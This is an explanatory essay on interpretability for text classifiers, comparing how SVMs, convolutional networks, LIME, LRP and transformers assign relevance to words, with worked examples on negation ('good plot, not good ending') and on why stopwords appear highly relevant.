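A convolutional network's filters cover several neighbouring words, so the network can respond to "not good" without a separate feature for the pair. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) examined how filters do this in networks trained on product and business reviews. One filter for positive phrases gave "'m really pleased" a total of 9.50, with "pleased" contributing 5.05. In "'m not pleased", "not" contributed −3.40, which cut the total to 4.24, below the threshold at which the filter's output was informative about the category.

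Inside the filter, the word scores still add up. In the middle position, "not" contributed the same −3.40 before "useful" and "good" as before "pleased". The network can do more than a linear classifier because it applies a nonlinear function after the addition. For example, if a word's value is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, then max(0, "not" + "good" − 1) is 1 only when both words are present. A classifier can give "good" a weight of +1 and "bad" a weight of −1, subtract twice this quantity, and add twice the corresponding quantity for "not" and "bad". The four reviews then get scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1, which are all correct.

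A filter can still learn a misleading average. Jacovi and colleagues found one that treated "go wrong" as positive, because the restaurant and business reviews nearly always used it in phrases like "can't go wrong". A complaint that things often go wrong could activate the same filter.

In 2013, the recursive neural tensor network, which builds up a sentence's meaning by combining its words along its grammatical structure, handled negation much better than naive Bayes with word pairs. On 21 positive sentences and their negated versions, the network correctly reversed the sentiment in 15 cases (71.4%) and naive Bayes in four (19.0%). For negated negative sentences, the result only had to become less negative, since "not terrible" doesn't mean good. The network succeeded in 81.8% of those cases and naive Bayes in 27.3%. The samples were small, but the gap was large enough to suggest that combining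 words in order helps.

Language models use far more context, but they still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" For questions a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%. The six open models ranged from 37.4% to 71.1%. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

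People rarely ask questions like these, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, so the results don't measure how often models misread a negated opinion in a review. The failure is also partly due to training. After Yoon and colleagues trained one open model, Gemma 3-12B, on negated questions from one collection, the share of changed answers on five other collections rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

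*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that LLM accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation was a prefix, such as "un-", or the word "not". The form of negation also matters in a linear bag-of-words model, where "unhappy" is a separate word type with its own weight, while "not happy" is scored by adding the weights of "not" and "happy".

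Zhou and colleagues studied what happens inside six open models when they complete phrases such as "an animal that cannot fly is a". For each phrase, they compared the model's scores for a correct and an incorrect answer, so guessing would be right half the time. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the phrases without negation but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Adding the negation shifted the scores towards the correct answer in at least 95% of cases, but not always far enough for the correct answer to score higher.

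They traced part of the problem to attention, the component that moves information between word positions. Some attention in the later layers favoured words commonly associated with the phrase, such as "bird" with "fly", even when the phrase was negated. Switching off attention from a chosen layer onwards raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. That range may be slightly optimistic, because they chose the best layer for each model using the same phrases. An explanation that measured how "not" shifted these scores could faithfully give the word relevance for the correct answer, even in the many cases where the model scored the wrong answer higher.

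## One value per word type against one value per word position

When a linear bag-of-words classifier reads "good plot, not good ending", its explanation has a single value for "good", shared by both occurrences. The explanation of a neural network that reads the words in order can have a positive value for the first "good" and a negative value for the second. The two heatmaps look alike, but their colours represent different quantities. Part of the difference between the SVM and the networks disappears once both heatmaps show the same quantity.

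### Converting one kind of value into the other

The relevance of a word type is the sum of the relevances of all positions where the word occurs. Summing keeps the total for the text the same but hides any differences between occurrences. If a text contains "good" twice, with relevances of +2 and −1, the word type has a relevance of +1.

Going from types to positions requires a rule, since many sets of position values have the same sum. For a linear classifier with raw counts, the natural rule is equal division. Suppose a word has weight w and document-frequency factor f and occurs m times, and let L be the length of the post's vector before normalisation. The word type contributes w·m·f/L, which is m equal parts of w·f/L. With the bias included, each occurrence gets

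r = w·f/L + b/(D·m),

where D is again the number of distinct words in the post. Apart from its effect on L, the count has dropped out of the main term. This affects stopwords most, because a high count was one of the reasons why "the" had such a large value.

With logarithmic counts, each occurrence of a word adds less than the one before. The first "the" in a post adds 1 to the count and the twentieth adds only 0.05. But the classifier's input doesn't record which "the" came first, so equal division is still the only rule that gives identical occurrences the same value.

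In the invented 400-word post about space, "the" had half the weight of "orbit" but slightly more relevance. The table shows how that relevance appears in a heatmap.

| Word | Occurrences | Relevance of the word type | Total colour if each occurrence shows the full value | Value of each occurrence after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 20 | 0.0270 | 0.540 | 0.0014 |
| orbit | 2 | 0.0253 | 0.051 | 0.0127 |

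If every occurrence of a word shows the word's full value, the post contains more than ten times as much colour for "the" as for "orbit", although the two words contribute almost equally to the score. If each word's value is instead divided among its occurrences, the values add up to the score again, and each "orbit" is about nine times as deeply coloured as each "the".

Division has a drawback too, because it spreads the influence of "the" over twenty marks so pale that a reader may overlook them. For a linear classifier, a list of each word type and its total would be clearer than either heatmap.

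### Which values the published heatmaps use

Arras and colleagues write that they computed the SVM's relevances per bag-of-words feature, so a word has the same relevance wherever it occurs, while the network's heatmap shows one value per word position. They don't say whether they divided each of the SVM's values among the word's occurrences. The strong colours of "the", "is" and "of" suggest that they didn't, because these colours are much easier to explain if every occurrence shows the full value. In the invented post, "the" needs less than half the weight of "orbit" to match its shade with full values, but almost five times the weight with divided values.

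If so, the two heatmaps differ partly because of how Arras and colleagues drew them. Dividing the SVM's values would make its stopwords paler without changing the classifier. "Sickness", "mental" and "distress" would still be blue, since this division can't change a value's sign.

The lists of top words have the same problem. The SVM's list ranks word types by their total relevance in one post, so the value for "she" combines all eighteen occurrences. The network assigns relevance per position, so its list presumably ranks single occurrences. If the SVM's list also ranked single occurrences, each "she" would have an eighteenth of that value and would probably not make the top twenty.

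### Layer-wise relevance propagation through a convolutional network

In the two-word network of Arras and colleagues, each of the 800 filters also adds a bias to its weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's highest result. LRP goes through the network's steps in reverse.

It starts at the output layer, the linear classifier that turns the 800 numbers into a score for each category. Let hⱼ be the number the network kept for filter j, uⱼ the weight of that filter for the category, b the bias and F the number of filters. The relevance of filter j is

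Rⱼ = uⱼhⱼ + b/F.

This is the SVM's rule with filters in place of words. LRP computes each filter's share as a fraction of the score, and the fractions become unstable when the score is close to zero. Arras and colleagues therefore add 0.01 to the denominator, or subtract it if the score is negative, and divide the same amount among the numerators so that the shares still add up to the score.

The pooling step assigns all of Rⱼ to the pair of words that produced hⱼ. Every other pair gets zero relevance from this filter, even if its value was almost as high.

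At the convolution, LRP divides Rⱼ among the 600 numbers in the embeddings of the two words. An input with value x and filter weight v receives

Rⱼ · (x·v + cⱼ/600) / hⱼ,

where cⱼ is the filter's bias. The last step is to add up the 300 values of each word, over all the filters that picked a pair containing it. The result is one number per position, and the numbers add up to the score.

If the output bias is small, Rⱼ/hⱼ is uⱼ, and the input's relevance is uⱼ times (x·v + cⱼ/600). This is weight times value plus an equal share of a bias, as in the SVM. With the winning pairs fixed, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and LRP treats it as one. But the winning pairs vary from text to text, so the same word can effectively have a different weight in every text and at every position.

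Arras and colleagues attribute the network's sparse heatmaps to max-pooling, which allows sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. The 800 winning pairs contain 1,600 words, and a post has at most 400, so the pairs could cover every word four times. The heatmap can be sparse only if many filters select the same pairs or many of the winning pairs have very little relevance.

Some winners seem unimportant, since every filter has a winning group of words even in a text that contains nothing the filter responds to strongly. In a favourable product review, for example, a filter that counts towards the negative category picked "looking and offers". Jacovi and colleagues call such winners accidental. They set a threshold for each filter of a film-review network and replaced all values below it with zero. This removed about 44% of the values, and accuracy rose slightly.

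A stopword such as "and" can get relevance in a convolutional network too, merely because nothing else in the text scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues suggest leaving words selected for this reason out of the explanation. This makes the explanation shorter and easier to read, but it no longer accounts for the original network's full score.

### "Good plot, not good ending"

A toy network with two filters can give two occurrences of the same word different values. Each word is represented by two numbers. The first is 1 for "good" and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for "not" and 0 otherwise. Each filter takes a word and the word before it as input, and an empty position precedes the first word of the text.

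Filter A adds 1 if the word is "good" and subtracts 1 if the word before it is "not". Its output weight is +2. Filter B adds 1 if the word is "good", adds 1 if the word before it is "not", and always subtracts 1, so it is positive only for "not good". Its output weight is −2. The output has no bias.

| Pair | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) good | 1 | 0 |
| good plot | 0 | 0 |
| plot not | 0 | 0 |
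| not good | 0 | 1 |
| good ending | 0 | 0 |

The highest value is 1 for both filters, so the score is 2·1 − 2·1 = 0. LRP gives filter A a relevance of +2 and filter B −2. The +2 goes to the pair with the first "good", and then all of it goes to "good" because the empty position contributed nothing and the filter has no bias.

The −2 goes to the pair "not good", which has four inputs, two for each word. Each input takes a quarter of the filter's bias of −1, or −0.25. For the word "not", the input that marks "not" has 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the input that marks "good" has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Multiplying these by −2 gives −1.5 and +0.5, which add up to −1. The same calculation gives −1 for the second "good".

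A linear classifier that uses raw counts, with weights of 1 for "good" and −2 for "not", also gives this text a score of 0. The table compares the explanations.

| Word | Linear, full value at each occurrence | Linear, divided | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| plot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| good | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| ending | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the linear values corrects the sum but can't make the second "good" negative. The network's explanation can, because filter B responds differently to "good" when "not" comes before it. Adding up the network's values for each word type gives +1 for "good" and −1 for "not", which hides the difference between the two occurrences of "good".

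The −1 for the second "good" depends partly on the method. Assigning all of filter B's bias to "not" would give "not" 0 and the second "good" −2. Assigning it all to "good" would reverse these values, and in both cases the values would still add up to the score. The equal division that Arras and colleagues use treats the two words alike, which is an advantage because filter B needs both to activate.

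Shapley values, which average each word's contribution over all orders of adding the words, are different again. With an empty text as the baseline, the first "good" gets +1.67, "not" gets −1.33 and the second "good" gets only −0.33. The second "good" is less negative because in some orders it is added before "not" and counts as praise. Both methods agree on the signs, but the exact shade of blue is not very reliable.

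LRP also misses part of what "not" does. In filter A, "not" cancels the second "good", so the pair "not good" scores 0 and doesn't win. Pairs that don't win get no relevance, so the relevances don't show this cancellation. If the network had only filter A and the text were just "not good ending", the score and all the relevances would be 0, although without "not" the score would be +2.

Real filters behave similarly. In Jacovi and colleagues' filter for positive phrases, "is surprisingly good" scores 9.42 and "is not good" only 1.70. When a phrase scores this low, another phrase in the text will often score higher, and the low-scoring phrase then drops out of the explanation. Jacovi and colleagues propose marking these cases separately, as groups in which a strongly negative word offset strongly positive ones. This would be useful in heatmaps of reviews, where the main thing to explain is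 often the absence of expected praise.

### Values per position without context

An explanation can assign a value to each position even when the network doesn't use the neighbouring words. The one-word network of Arras and colleagues gets one value per position, but each of its filters covers a single word, so two occurrences of "good" produce identical filter values whatever stands next to them.

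Their relevances can still differ, because the pooling step selects only one position. With a width-one filter for "good" and an output weight of +2, both occurrences in "good plot, not good ending" tie for the highest value. The program picks one, often the first, and the heatmap shows +2 for that "good" and 0 for the other. This difference comes from the tie-breaking rule, though a reader could mistake it for evidence that the network handles negation.

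Wider filters can also have ties. In "good plot, good cast", filter A has a value of 1 at both occurrences of "good", and LRP gives +2 to one of them. Deleting that word leaves the score at +2 because filter A still has a value of 1 at the other "good". The relevance correctly identifies the position that supplied the value but overstates how much the score depends on it.

The one-word network keeps only the highest value of each filter, so it ignores word order and how often a word occurs. It therefore gives "good plot, not bad ending" and "bad plot, not good ending" the same score. In that sense it is a bag-of-words model, though not a linear one. It can detect that a text contains both "not" and "good" by using one filter for "good", one for "not" and one that responds equally to either. The sum of the first two values minus the third is 1 if both words are present and 0 if only one is.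 But the network can't determine whether "not" applies to "good".

On the newsgroup posts, the one-word network was almost as accurate as the two-word network, so recognising topics evidently required little context. Arras and colleagues also compared the networks by deleting words, which they did by replacing each word's embedding with zeros. From the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words, they took those each network had classified correctly and deleted up to 50 words per post in order of relevance. Accuracy fell faster for the two-word and three-word networks than for the one-word network.

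They suggest that deleting a word also makes its neighbours' meaning less clear to the wider networks, and call this weak evidence that those networks use combinations of words. The evidence is weak because the networks also differ in other ways. For instance, deleting one word changes two pairs in the two-word network, which could lower the score even if the filters had learned nothing useful about word combinations.

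The experiment also makes it harder to attribute the network's more readable heatmaps to context. All three networks use max-pooling and pretrained embeddings, either of which could reduce the relevance of stopwords. Arras and colleagues show heatmaps only for the two-word network. A heatmap of the one-word network for the same post would help separate the effect of context from other factors.

### LIME gives one value per word type

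Some explanation methods give one value per word type even when the model distinguishes positions. LIME, the word-deleting method that Lai and colleagues applied to the burrito review, does this by default. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2021), LIME takes a text with d distinct words, picks a random number between 1 and d, chooses that many word types, deletes every occurrence of each, and runs the classifier on the shortened text. If "good" occurs ten times and is chosen, LIME deletes all ten occurrences.

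It does this 5,000 times by default and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are left. Texts with few deletions count for more in the fit. If s of the d words are gone, the weight of the text is

exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. A text that has lost half its words has a weight of 0.50, and one that has lost three quarters has a weight of 0.14. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

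LIME can't show that the toy network treats the two occurrences of "good" differently, because it never deletes only one of them. If all shortened texts counted equally, it would give "good" +1.17 and "not" −0.83, and also +0.17 each to "plot" and "ending", which don't affect the network's score. A linear model can't represent that "not" matters only when "good" is present, so part of the error ends up in the coefficients of the other two words. The coefficients and the constant term add up to 0.83, but the network's score is 0.

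eli5, whose text explainer works in a similar way, warns of this limit in its documentation. By default, its linear model can't imitate a classifier that reacts to a word at the beginning of a document but not at the end. An option makes the explanation depend on position, at the cost of more noise and a need for more shortened texts. The default also includes pairs of neighbouring words, which according to the documentation can give similar results in practice. For "not good", a pair would indeed capture what matters.

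For a linear classifier, one value per word type is all there is to find, and Mardaoui and Garreau worked out which value LIME finds. If the text has many distinct words, each makes up a small part of the vector's squared length, and the bandwidth is large, the coefficient of word i is approximately

1.36 · wᵢ · xᵢ,

where wᵢ is the classifier's weight and xᵢ is the TF-IDF value. The constant is above 1 because deleting other words shortens the vector, and normalisation then enlarges the values that remain. Since it is the same for every word, it doesn't affect the ranking.

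Mardaoui and Garreau tested the formula on a text with 29 distinct words. They ran LIME 100 times with its default settings, and the coefficients matched the prediction very well, even though the default bandwidth isn't large. This test is more reassuring than their general guarantee that LIME's result stabilizes with enough shortened texts, because the number of texts in that guarantee grows with d⁹, and 29⁹ is already about 14 trillion. They also show that the bandwidth can matter a lot for other models. In one example, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

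The formula means that LIME reproduces the stopword relevance of a linear classifier. In the invented space post, LIME would give "the" about 0.045 and "orbit" about 0.043, ranking them in the same order as weight times value. The fit is slightly less exact here because "the" makes up 11% of the squared length. LIME and LRP agree on "the", but this is not independent evidence that the word matters to the topic, because both methods compute nearly the same product.

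Mardaoui and Garreau write that TF-IDF keeps common words such as "the" from getting a high weight. But their version of the formula includes the leading 1, so "the" can still have the highest value in a long text, and LIME's explanation would reflect this.

### What a position holds in a transformer

In a convolutional network with width-two filters, information from a word reaches only its immediate neighbours before pooling. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mix information much more widely. A transformer starts with one embedding per token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). In every layer, attention adds information from other positions to each position. After several layers, the list of numbers at the position of "the" also contains information about other words in the text.

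Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, measured how much information about a text's topic is present in the representations of its function words. They used 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, such as oncology and neurology, and two bidirectional transformers, ModernBERT and BigBird. For each abstract and each layer, they averaged the representations of all determiners, pronouns and prepositions, and trained a logistic regression to predict the specialty from that average. They did the same with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

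In the early layers, the content words predicted the specialty well and the function words did much worse. Around layer 19, accuracy rose for both, but far more steeply for the function words. By then, the positions of words like "the" and "of" contained almost as much information about the specialty as the positions of the technical terms.

The result is for the average over all function words in an abstract, so a single "the" may hold little information about the topic. It also shows only that a classifier can read the topic from these positions, and the transformer itself may not use that information.

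Models that read only from left to right also store context at function words. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) took a single token's representations from all layers of a language model and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. A better reconstruction implies that the token's position contains more information about that text. On Wikipedia passages, determiners and punctuation marks gave the best reconstructions, and nouns gave some of the worst. The pattern held for every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined.

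They also deleted such tokens from MMLU, a test with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, a test that hides facts in long texts. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B. For the last column, GPT-4o deleted only the stopwords and punctuation that it classified as unnecessary for the meaning.

| Test | Original | No stopwords | No punctuation | No articles | Deletions by GPT-4o |
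|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.0% | 36.5% | 41.9% | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| BABILong | 38.8% | 33.1% | 35.9% | 38.9% | 36.0% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues take the losses as evidence that language models store important context at these tokens, but the table supports this only modestly. Deleting all stopwords can change a question's meaning, and even GPT-4o's careful deletions leave text unlike the model's training text. The researchers didn't delete the same number of other words for comparison. Removing the articles also made no difference on BABILong for this model.

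*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) reports such a comparison, made by adding tokens to the text. Commas at clause boundaries reduced a decline in the model's predictions over 40 to 80 tokens, and the benefit was specific to function tokens when compared with matched content words. The benefit depended on where the commas were placed, and a higher density of tokens didn't explain it. This is better evidence that punctuation helps a model keep track of context, though the test concerned predicting text, not classifying it.

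Because of this mixing, we need to know which layer a relevance value applies to. Suppose a simplified classifier reads "the kidney", where "kidney" is worth 1 for the medicine category and "the" is worth 0. Attention leaves the position of "kidney" unchanged but fills the position of "the" with 20% "the" and 80% "kidney". The classifier then adds the values at the two positions, for a score of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8.

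An explanation that stops at this later layer gives the position of "the" a relevance of 0.8. One that continues back to the input gives "the" 0 and "kidney" 1.8. In both, the relevances add up to the score, and each explanation is faithful to the layer it describes. A reader who sees the first as a heatmap would probably mistake the 0.8 for the kind of stopword relevance found in the SVM, although all of it came from "kidney".

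Even an explanation that continues back to the input can miss part of a word's effect, because in a real transformer the percentages in the mixture depend on the words themselves. If another word in place of "the" had taken in only 30% of "kidney", the score would have been 1.3. So "the" affected the score by determining how much of "kidney" the classifier counted a second time. An explanation that treats the percentages as fixed leaves this out and gives "the" a relevance of 0, even though deleting the word and its position would lower the score by 0.8.

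## What measurements say about the two kinds of explanation

Arras and colleagues also compared the networks' explanations with those of a linear SVM using a score, the explanatory power index, because heatmaps of a single post can't show which are better. The best network scored slightly higher than the SVM, but the networks scored lower when each word position had a single value, as in a heatmap.

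### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues call one model more explainable than another if its relevances are more useful for a related task, here sorting the posts again. They turn the explanation of each test post into a list of numbers, called the summary vector, and test whether posts with similar vectors belong to the same newsgroup.

For the SVM, the summary vector is simply the list of relevances, with one entry per word of the vocabulary and zeros for absent words. For a network, they multiply the embedding of each word by the word's relevance and add up the results:

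d = Σₜ Rₜ·xₜ,

where xₜ is the embedding of the word at position t and Rₜ its relevance. A second version skips the step of adding up a word's 300 relevances and multiplies each embedding number by its own relevance:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢₜ·xᵢₜ.

The second version can separate the senses of a word. Suppose "drive" has the embedding (1, 1), where the first number relates to computers and the second to cars. In a post about disks, the first number might have a relevance of 1.2 and the second −0.2, for a total of 1. The first version adds (1, 1) to the summary vector, which weights both senses equally. The second adds (1.2, −0.2), which keeps mainly the computer sense.

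The rest of the procedure is the same for all models. Arras and colleagues leave out the 25 test posts with one word or none, scale every summary vector to length one, and randomly split the posts in half. Each post in one half gets the category most common among its K nearest neighbours in the other half. They average the accuracy over ten random splits, repeat this for different values of K, and report the highest average as the index.

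| Model | Index, one relevance per embedding number | Index, one relevance per word | Accuracy of the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (one word per filter) | 0.8045 | 0.7792 | 0.7979 |
| Network 2 (two words) | 0.8076 | 0.7847 | 0.8019 |
| Network 3 (three words) | 0.8034 | 0.7793 | 0.7975 |
| SVM | – | 0.7978 | 0.8010 |

The claim that the network has more explanatory power is based on its score of 0.8076 against the SVM's 0.7978. Each half of a split has about 3,750 posts, so the gap amounts to about 37 posts. Arras and colleagues found it significant only at the 0.10 level, although they used 0.05 for their other comparisons. Their corrected resampled t-test is suitably strict, because the ten splits reuse the same posts and so are not independent experiments. With equal halves, the correction makes the standard error about 3.3 times larger than the ordinary formula would.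 However, they compared the best of four scores for the two-word network with the best of two for the SVM, which slightly favours the network.

The winning score also comes from 300 values per word. A heatmap can't show that many, so it shows their sum. With one value per word, the two-word network's index drops to 0.7847, which is 0.0131 below the SVM's. This gap is larger than the network's lead with 300 values. Arras and colleagues don't report a significance test for this comparison. All three networks score below the SVM on this measure, so the index doesn't support the idea that the network's heatmaps contain more information about the topic than the SVM's.

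Most of the networks' advantage over the SVM does not come from context. The one-word network's filters never cover two words at once, yet its index of 0.8045 is only 0.0031 below that of the two-word network. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score over the ten splits.

### Why the index stays close to the model's accuracy

All the scores in the middle columns are within about two percentage points of the accuracy of the model they explain. This is probably because the summary vector contains information about the model's prediction, since Arras and colleagues explain each post's score for the category that the model predicted.

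A worthless explanation method could score as high on the index as the scores in the table. Suppose a method ignored the words and gave every post with the same predicted category the same summary vector. A post's nearest neighbours would then be other posts with the same prediction. Most of them would really belong to that category, so the vote would normally return the model's own prediction, and the index would be about 0.80 for either model.

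Real summary vectors also depend on the words, but the sensitivity analysis results suggest that the prediction contributes a lot. For the SVM, sensitivity analysis gives each word in the post its squared weight for the predicted category, and the index is still 0.7837. Replacing only these squared weights with the same value for every word in the post lowers the index to 0.6669.

The best number of neighbours is 1 for summary vectors based on TF-IDF, which don't depend on any prediction, and between 7 and 14 for those based on LRP. This fits the account too, because averaging over more neighbours should help if posts with the same prediction form large clusters.

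Stopword relevance can improve the index even though a reader would find a highlighted "the" useless. Suppose the SVM assigns two posts to sci.med, and the only word they share is "the". If "the" has a value of 0.3 in both summary vectors, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2·0.3·0.3 = 1.82. Without "the" it would be 2. If "the" has a negative weight for sci.space, a post assigned to that group might have a value of −0.3, which puts it at a squared distance of 2.18 from the medical posts. Since nearly every post contains "the", it can bring posts with the same prediction closer together even if they use different topical words.

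### Two different vector spaces

The summary vectors have 300 dimensions for the networks and 70,631 for the SVM, and distance means something different in each space. In the SVM's space, a post where only "doctor" has relevance and one where only "physician" does are as far apart as a post about medicine and one about motorcycles. In the embedding space they are close, so part of any difference in the index could come from word2vec rather than the relevances.

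Arras and colleagues also report what each space achieves without a classifier, using TF-IDF values in place of relevances.

| Space | Every word weighted equally | TF-IDF | Best LRP score | Gain over TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (two-word network) | 0.6208 | 0.6816 | 0.8076 | 0.1260 |
| Bag of words (SVM) | 0.6669 | 0.7592 | 0.7978 | 0.0386 |

The embedding space starts with a lower score, probably because summing the embeddings of a few hundred words blurs the differences between posts. The network's relevances raise that score by 0.126, over three times the SVM's gain. The larger gain follows almost automatically from the lower start, because both models end up near 0.80, where their own accuracy would put them anyway. It is therefore not stronger evidence for the network than the final scores are.

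Arras and colleagues note that the network's summary vectors are much shorter, which makes documents easier to store and search but has little to do with whether a person can understand the explanation. One could separate the effect of the space from the effect of the relevances by weighting the same word2vec embeddings with the SVM's relevances and recomputing the index.

### Why deletion curves can't compare models

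Deletion tests, like the ones Arras and colleagues ran on their networks, are the usual alternative. If a model's accuracy falls faster when you delete one method's top-ranked words than when you delete another's, the first method has found words that matter more to that model.

The tests work well for this purpose. Arras and colleagues also ran them in the opposite direction, starting with posts that a network had misclassified and deleting the words with the most negative relevance for the correct category. Accuracy rose most when LRP chose the words. Deleting the words with the lowest sensitivity changed accuracy less than deleting random words, because a sensitivity near zero means a word has no effect, while a strongly negative relevance means it counts against the category.

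These tests excluded the SVM because deleting a word works differently in the two kinds of model. In a bag of words, deletion removes the whole word type, so deleting "the" from the invented space post would remove all twenty occurrences from its 400 words. Length normalisation then enlarges all the other values. In a network, the tests deleted a word by replacing the embedding at one position with zeros, which would leave the other nineteen occurrences of "the" in place.

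Deleting the same positions from the text and rerunning both models would remove this difference, but another would remain. Suppose one model bases its decision on four words and another relies equally on forty. Deleting the top four words would ruin the first model's prediction and hardly affect the second's, even if both explanations were perfectly accurate. The curves would reflect how the two models use redundant words, not how good their explanations are.

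The effect of deleting a word also depends on what replaces it. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that process scanned documents. Before testing any explanations, they replaced random parts of the input and measured how much performance fell. For LayoutLMv3, which combines a document's text, layout and page image, performance fell less when words were replaced with the mask token used in training than with a padding token or zeros. All three remove the word, so Saifullah and colleagues attribute the extra drop to inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Zeros may have caused the same problem in Arras and colleagues' networks, although those networks already used zeros for words without an embedding.

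Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on 17 measures. Occlusion, which deletes a small stretch of the input at a time and records the change in the output, was the most faithful overall. Most of their faithfulness measures also delete parts of the input and use the same replacement values as occlusion, which favors it over methods such as LRP or gradients that never delete anything. Occlusion may well deserve its rank, but these tests can't fully establish that.

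### The top words of linear, tree and neural models

In 2019, Lai and colleagues compared explanations more directly by checking which words ranked highest in the explanations of five models. These were the two SVMs discussed earlier, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words) and BERT, an early transformer. BERT was the most accurate on all three tasks (Yelp reviews, single sentences and fake hotel reviews).

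Each model has a built-in measure of word importance. For the SVMs it is the absolute weight, for XGBoost it is how much splitting on a word reduces the loss, and for the LSTM and BERT it is attention. Lai and colleagues measured the agreement between two lists of important words by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. The result is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no words in common.

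They print the top ten words for the burrito review, so we can calculate how much the lists for that review overlap. The table compares each list with the squared-penalty SVM's list. It includes clear function words but not adverbs such as "even" and "enough".

| Model | Function words, built-in | Overlap with SVM, built-in | Function words, LIME | Overlap with SVM, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | can | – | the, be, and, you | – |
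| XGBoost | is, can, at, to, and | 0.43 | you, to, at, can, and | 0.54 |
| LSTM | me, be | 0.33 | and | 0.43 |
| BERT | me, i | 0.05 | to, and | 0.18 |

BERT's built-in list also includes the full stop. So in this review at least, function words in the top ten are not unique to linear models, and the SVM has the fewest under the built-in measures.

The overlaps follow the pattern that Lai and colleagues found across the tasks. The SVM and XGBoost agree with each other more than either does with the neural networks, and LIME makes most pairs of models look more alike than their built-in measures do. Lai and colleagues suggest that LIME has this effect because it depends only on a model's predictions and not on how the model arrives at them. Agreement didn't reliably improve when they compared only the most important word, or when two models predicted the same category.

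The LSTM's attention, LIME and SHAP lists generally agreed less with one another than the SVM's three lists did. The result of comparing a linear explanation with a neural one therefore depends especially on which method produced the neural explanation.

The study can't show any benefit from one value per position, because Lai and colleagues converted all values to one per word type. For the LSTM, they averaged the attention on all occurrences of a word. An average doesn't grow with the number of occurrences, whereas the SVM relevances of Arras and colleagues do. The SVM's built-in measure also ignores the count, because it is just the weight. Both choices make it harder for a frequent stopword to rank at the top than in the newsgroup heatmaps.

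Across all the texts, models and methods, determiners ("the", "a", "this") made up a smaller share of the important words than of all words in the test set. They can still appear among the important words, as "the" does in LIME's list for the SVM on the burrito review.

Part of the under-representation may come from how words are counted. "The" makes up four of the burrito review's 67 words, or 6%, but it is only one of 54 word types, or about 2%, and can take only one of the ten places on a list. Even if the ten word types were picked at random from the review, "the" would make up well under 6% of the picks on average. A fair comparison would count each word type once per text in the background as well.

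### Why stopwords rank high in one transformer study and low in another

Recent findings on stopwords in transformers also seem to conflict. Saifullah and colleagues found that stopwords dominated LayoutLMv3's most relevant words. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh found in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) that function words had low relevance in GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2. These findings can both be right because the two groups measured different things.

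Saifullah and colleagues took the 1% of words with the largest relevance in each document and counted how often each word appeared in this group. They did this for five collections, including scanned letters, budgets, receipts and forms. They counted all stopwords under a single label, which was the most frequent for every collection and task.

Rahimi and colleagues had the language models predict the next word of stories told aloud and measured how much each of the ten preceding words contributed. The window moved forward one word at a time, so every word passed through all ten positions. They averaged the relevance for each part of speech. Interjections such as "oh" had the highest average in all three models, and adpositions such as "of" and "in" had the lowest. Function words clustered near the bottom, while content words varied widely, and adverbs and numerals scored barely higher than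 function words.

A count and an average can rank words in opposite orders for the same model. In an invented collection, "the" occurs 1,000 times and is among the most relevant words in 50 of those cases, while "invoice" occurs 20 times and is among them in 10. "The" ranks higher by count, but "invoice" ranks higher by average per occurrence, at 50% compared with 5%.

| Word | Occurrences | Times among the most relevant | Share of its occurrences |
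|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| invoice | 20 | 10 | 50% |

"The" appears among the most relevant words five times as often as "invoice", although each occurrence of "invoice" is ten times as likely to be among them. Grouping all stopwords under one label raises their count further, since other words are counted separately. Saifullah and colleagues think that frequency may explain much of the stopwords' dominance. Dividing the stopword count by the number of stopwords in the documents would test this.

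The explanation method could also have raised the stopwords' relevance in the document study. In discussing the word counts, Saifullah and colleagues don't specify which of the 13 methods produced the relevances. If it was occlusion, many stopwords got the same relevance as their neighbours. Their occlusion deletes eight tokens at a time and moves forward by four, so every token except those near the ends of the text is in exactly two deleted stretches, and the tokens fall into blocks of four that are always deleted together. If each token gets the average change over the stretches that contain it, the four tokens in a block have identical relevance. If "estimate for the year" were a block, "for" and "the" would be exactly as relevant as "estimate". The gradient methods that Rahimi and colleagues used give each token its own value.

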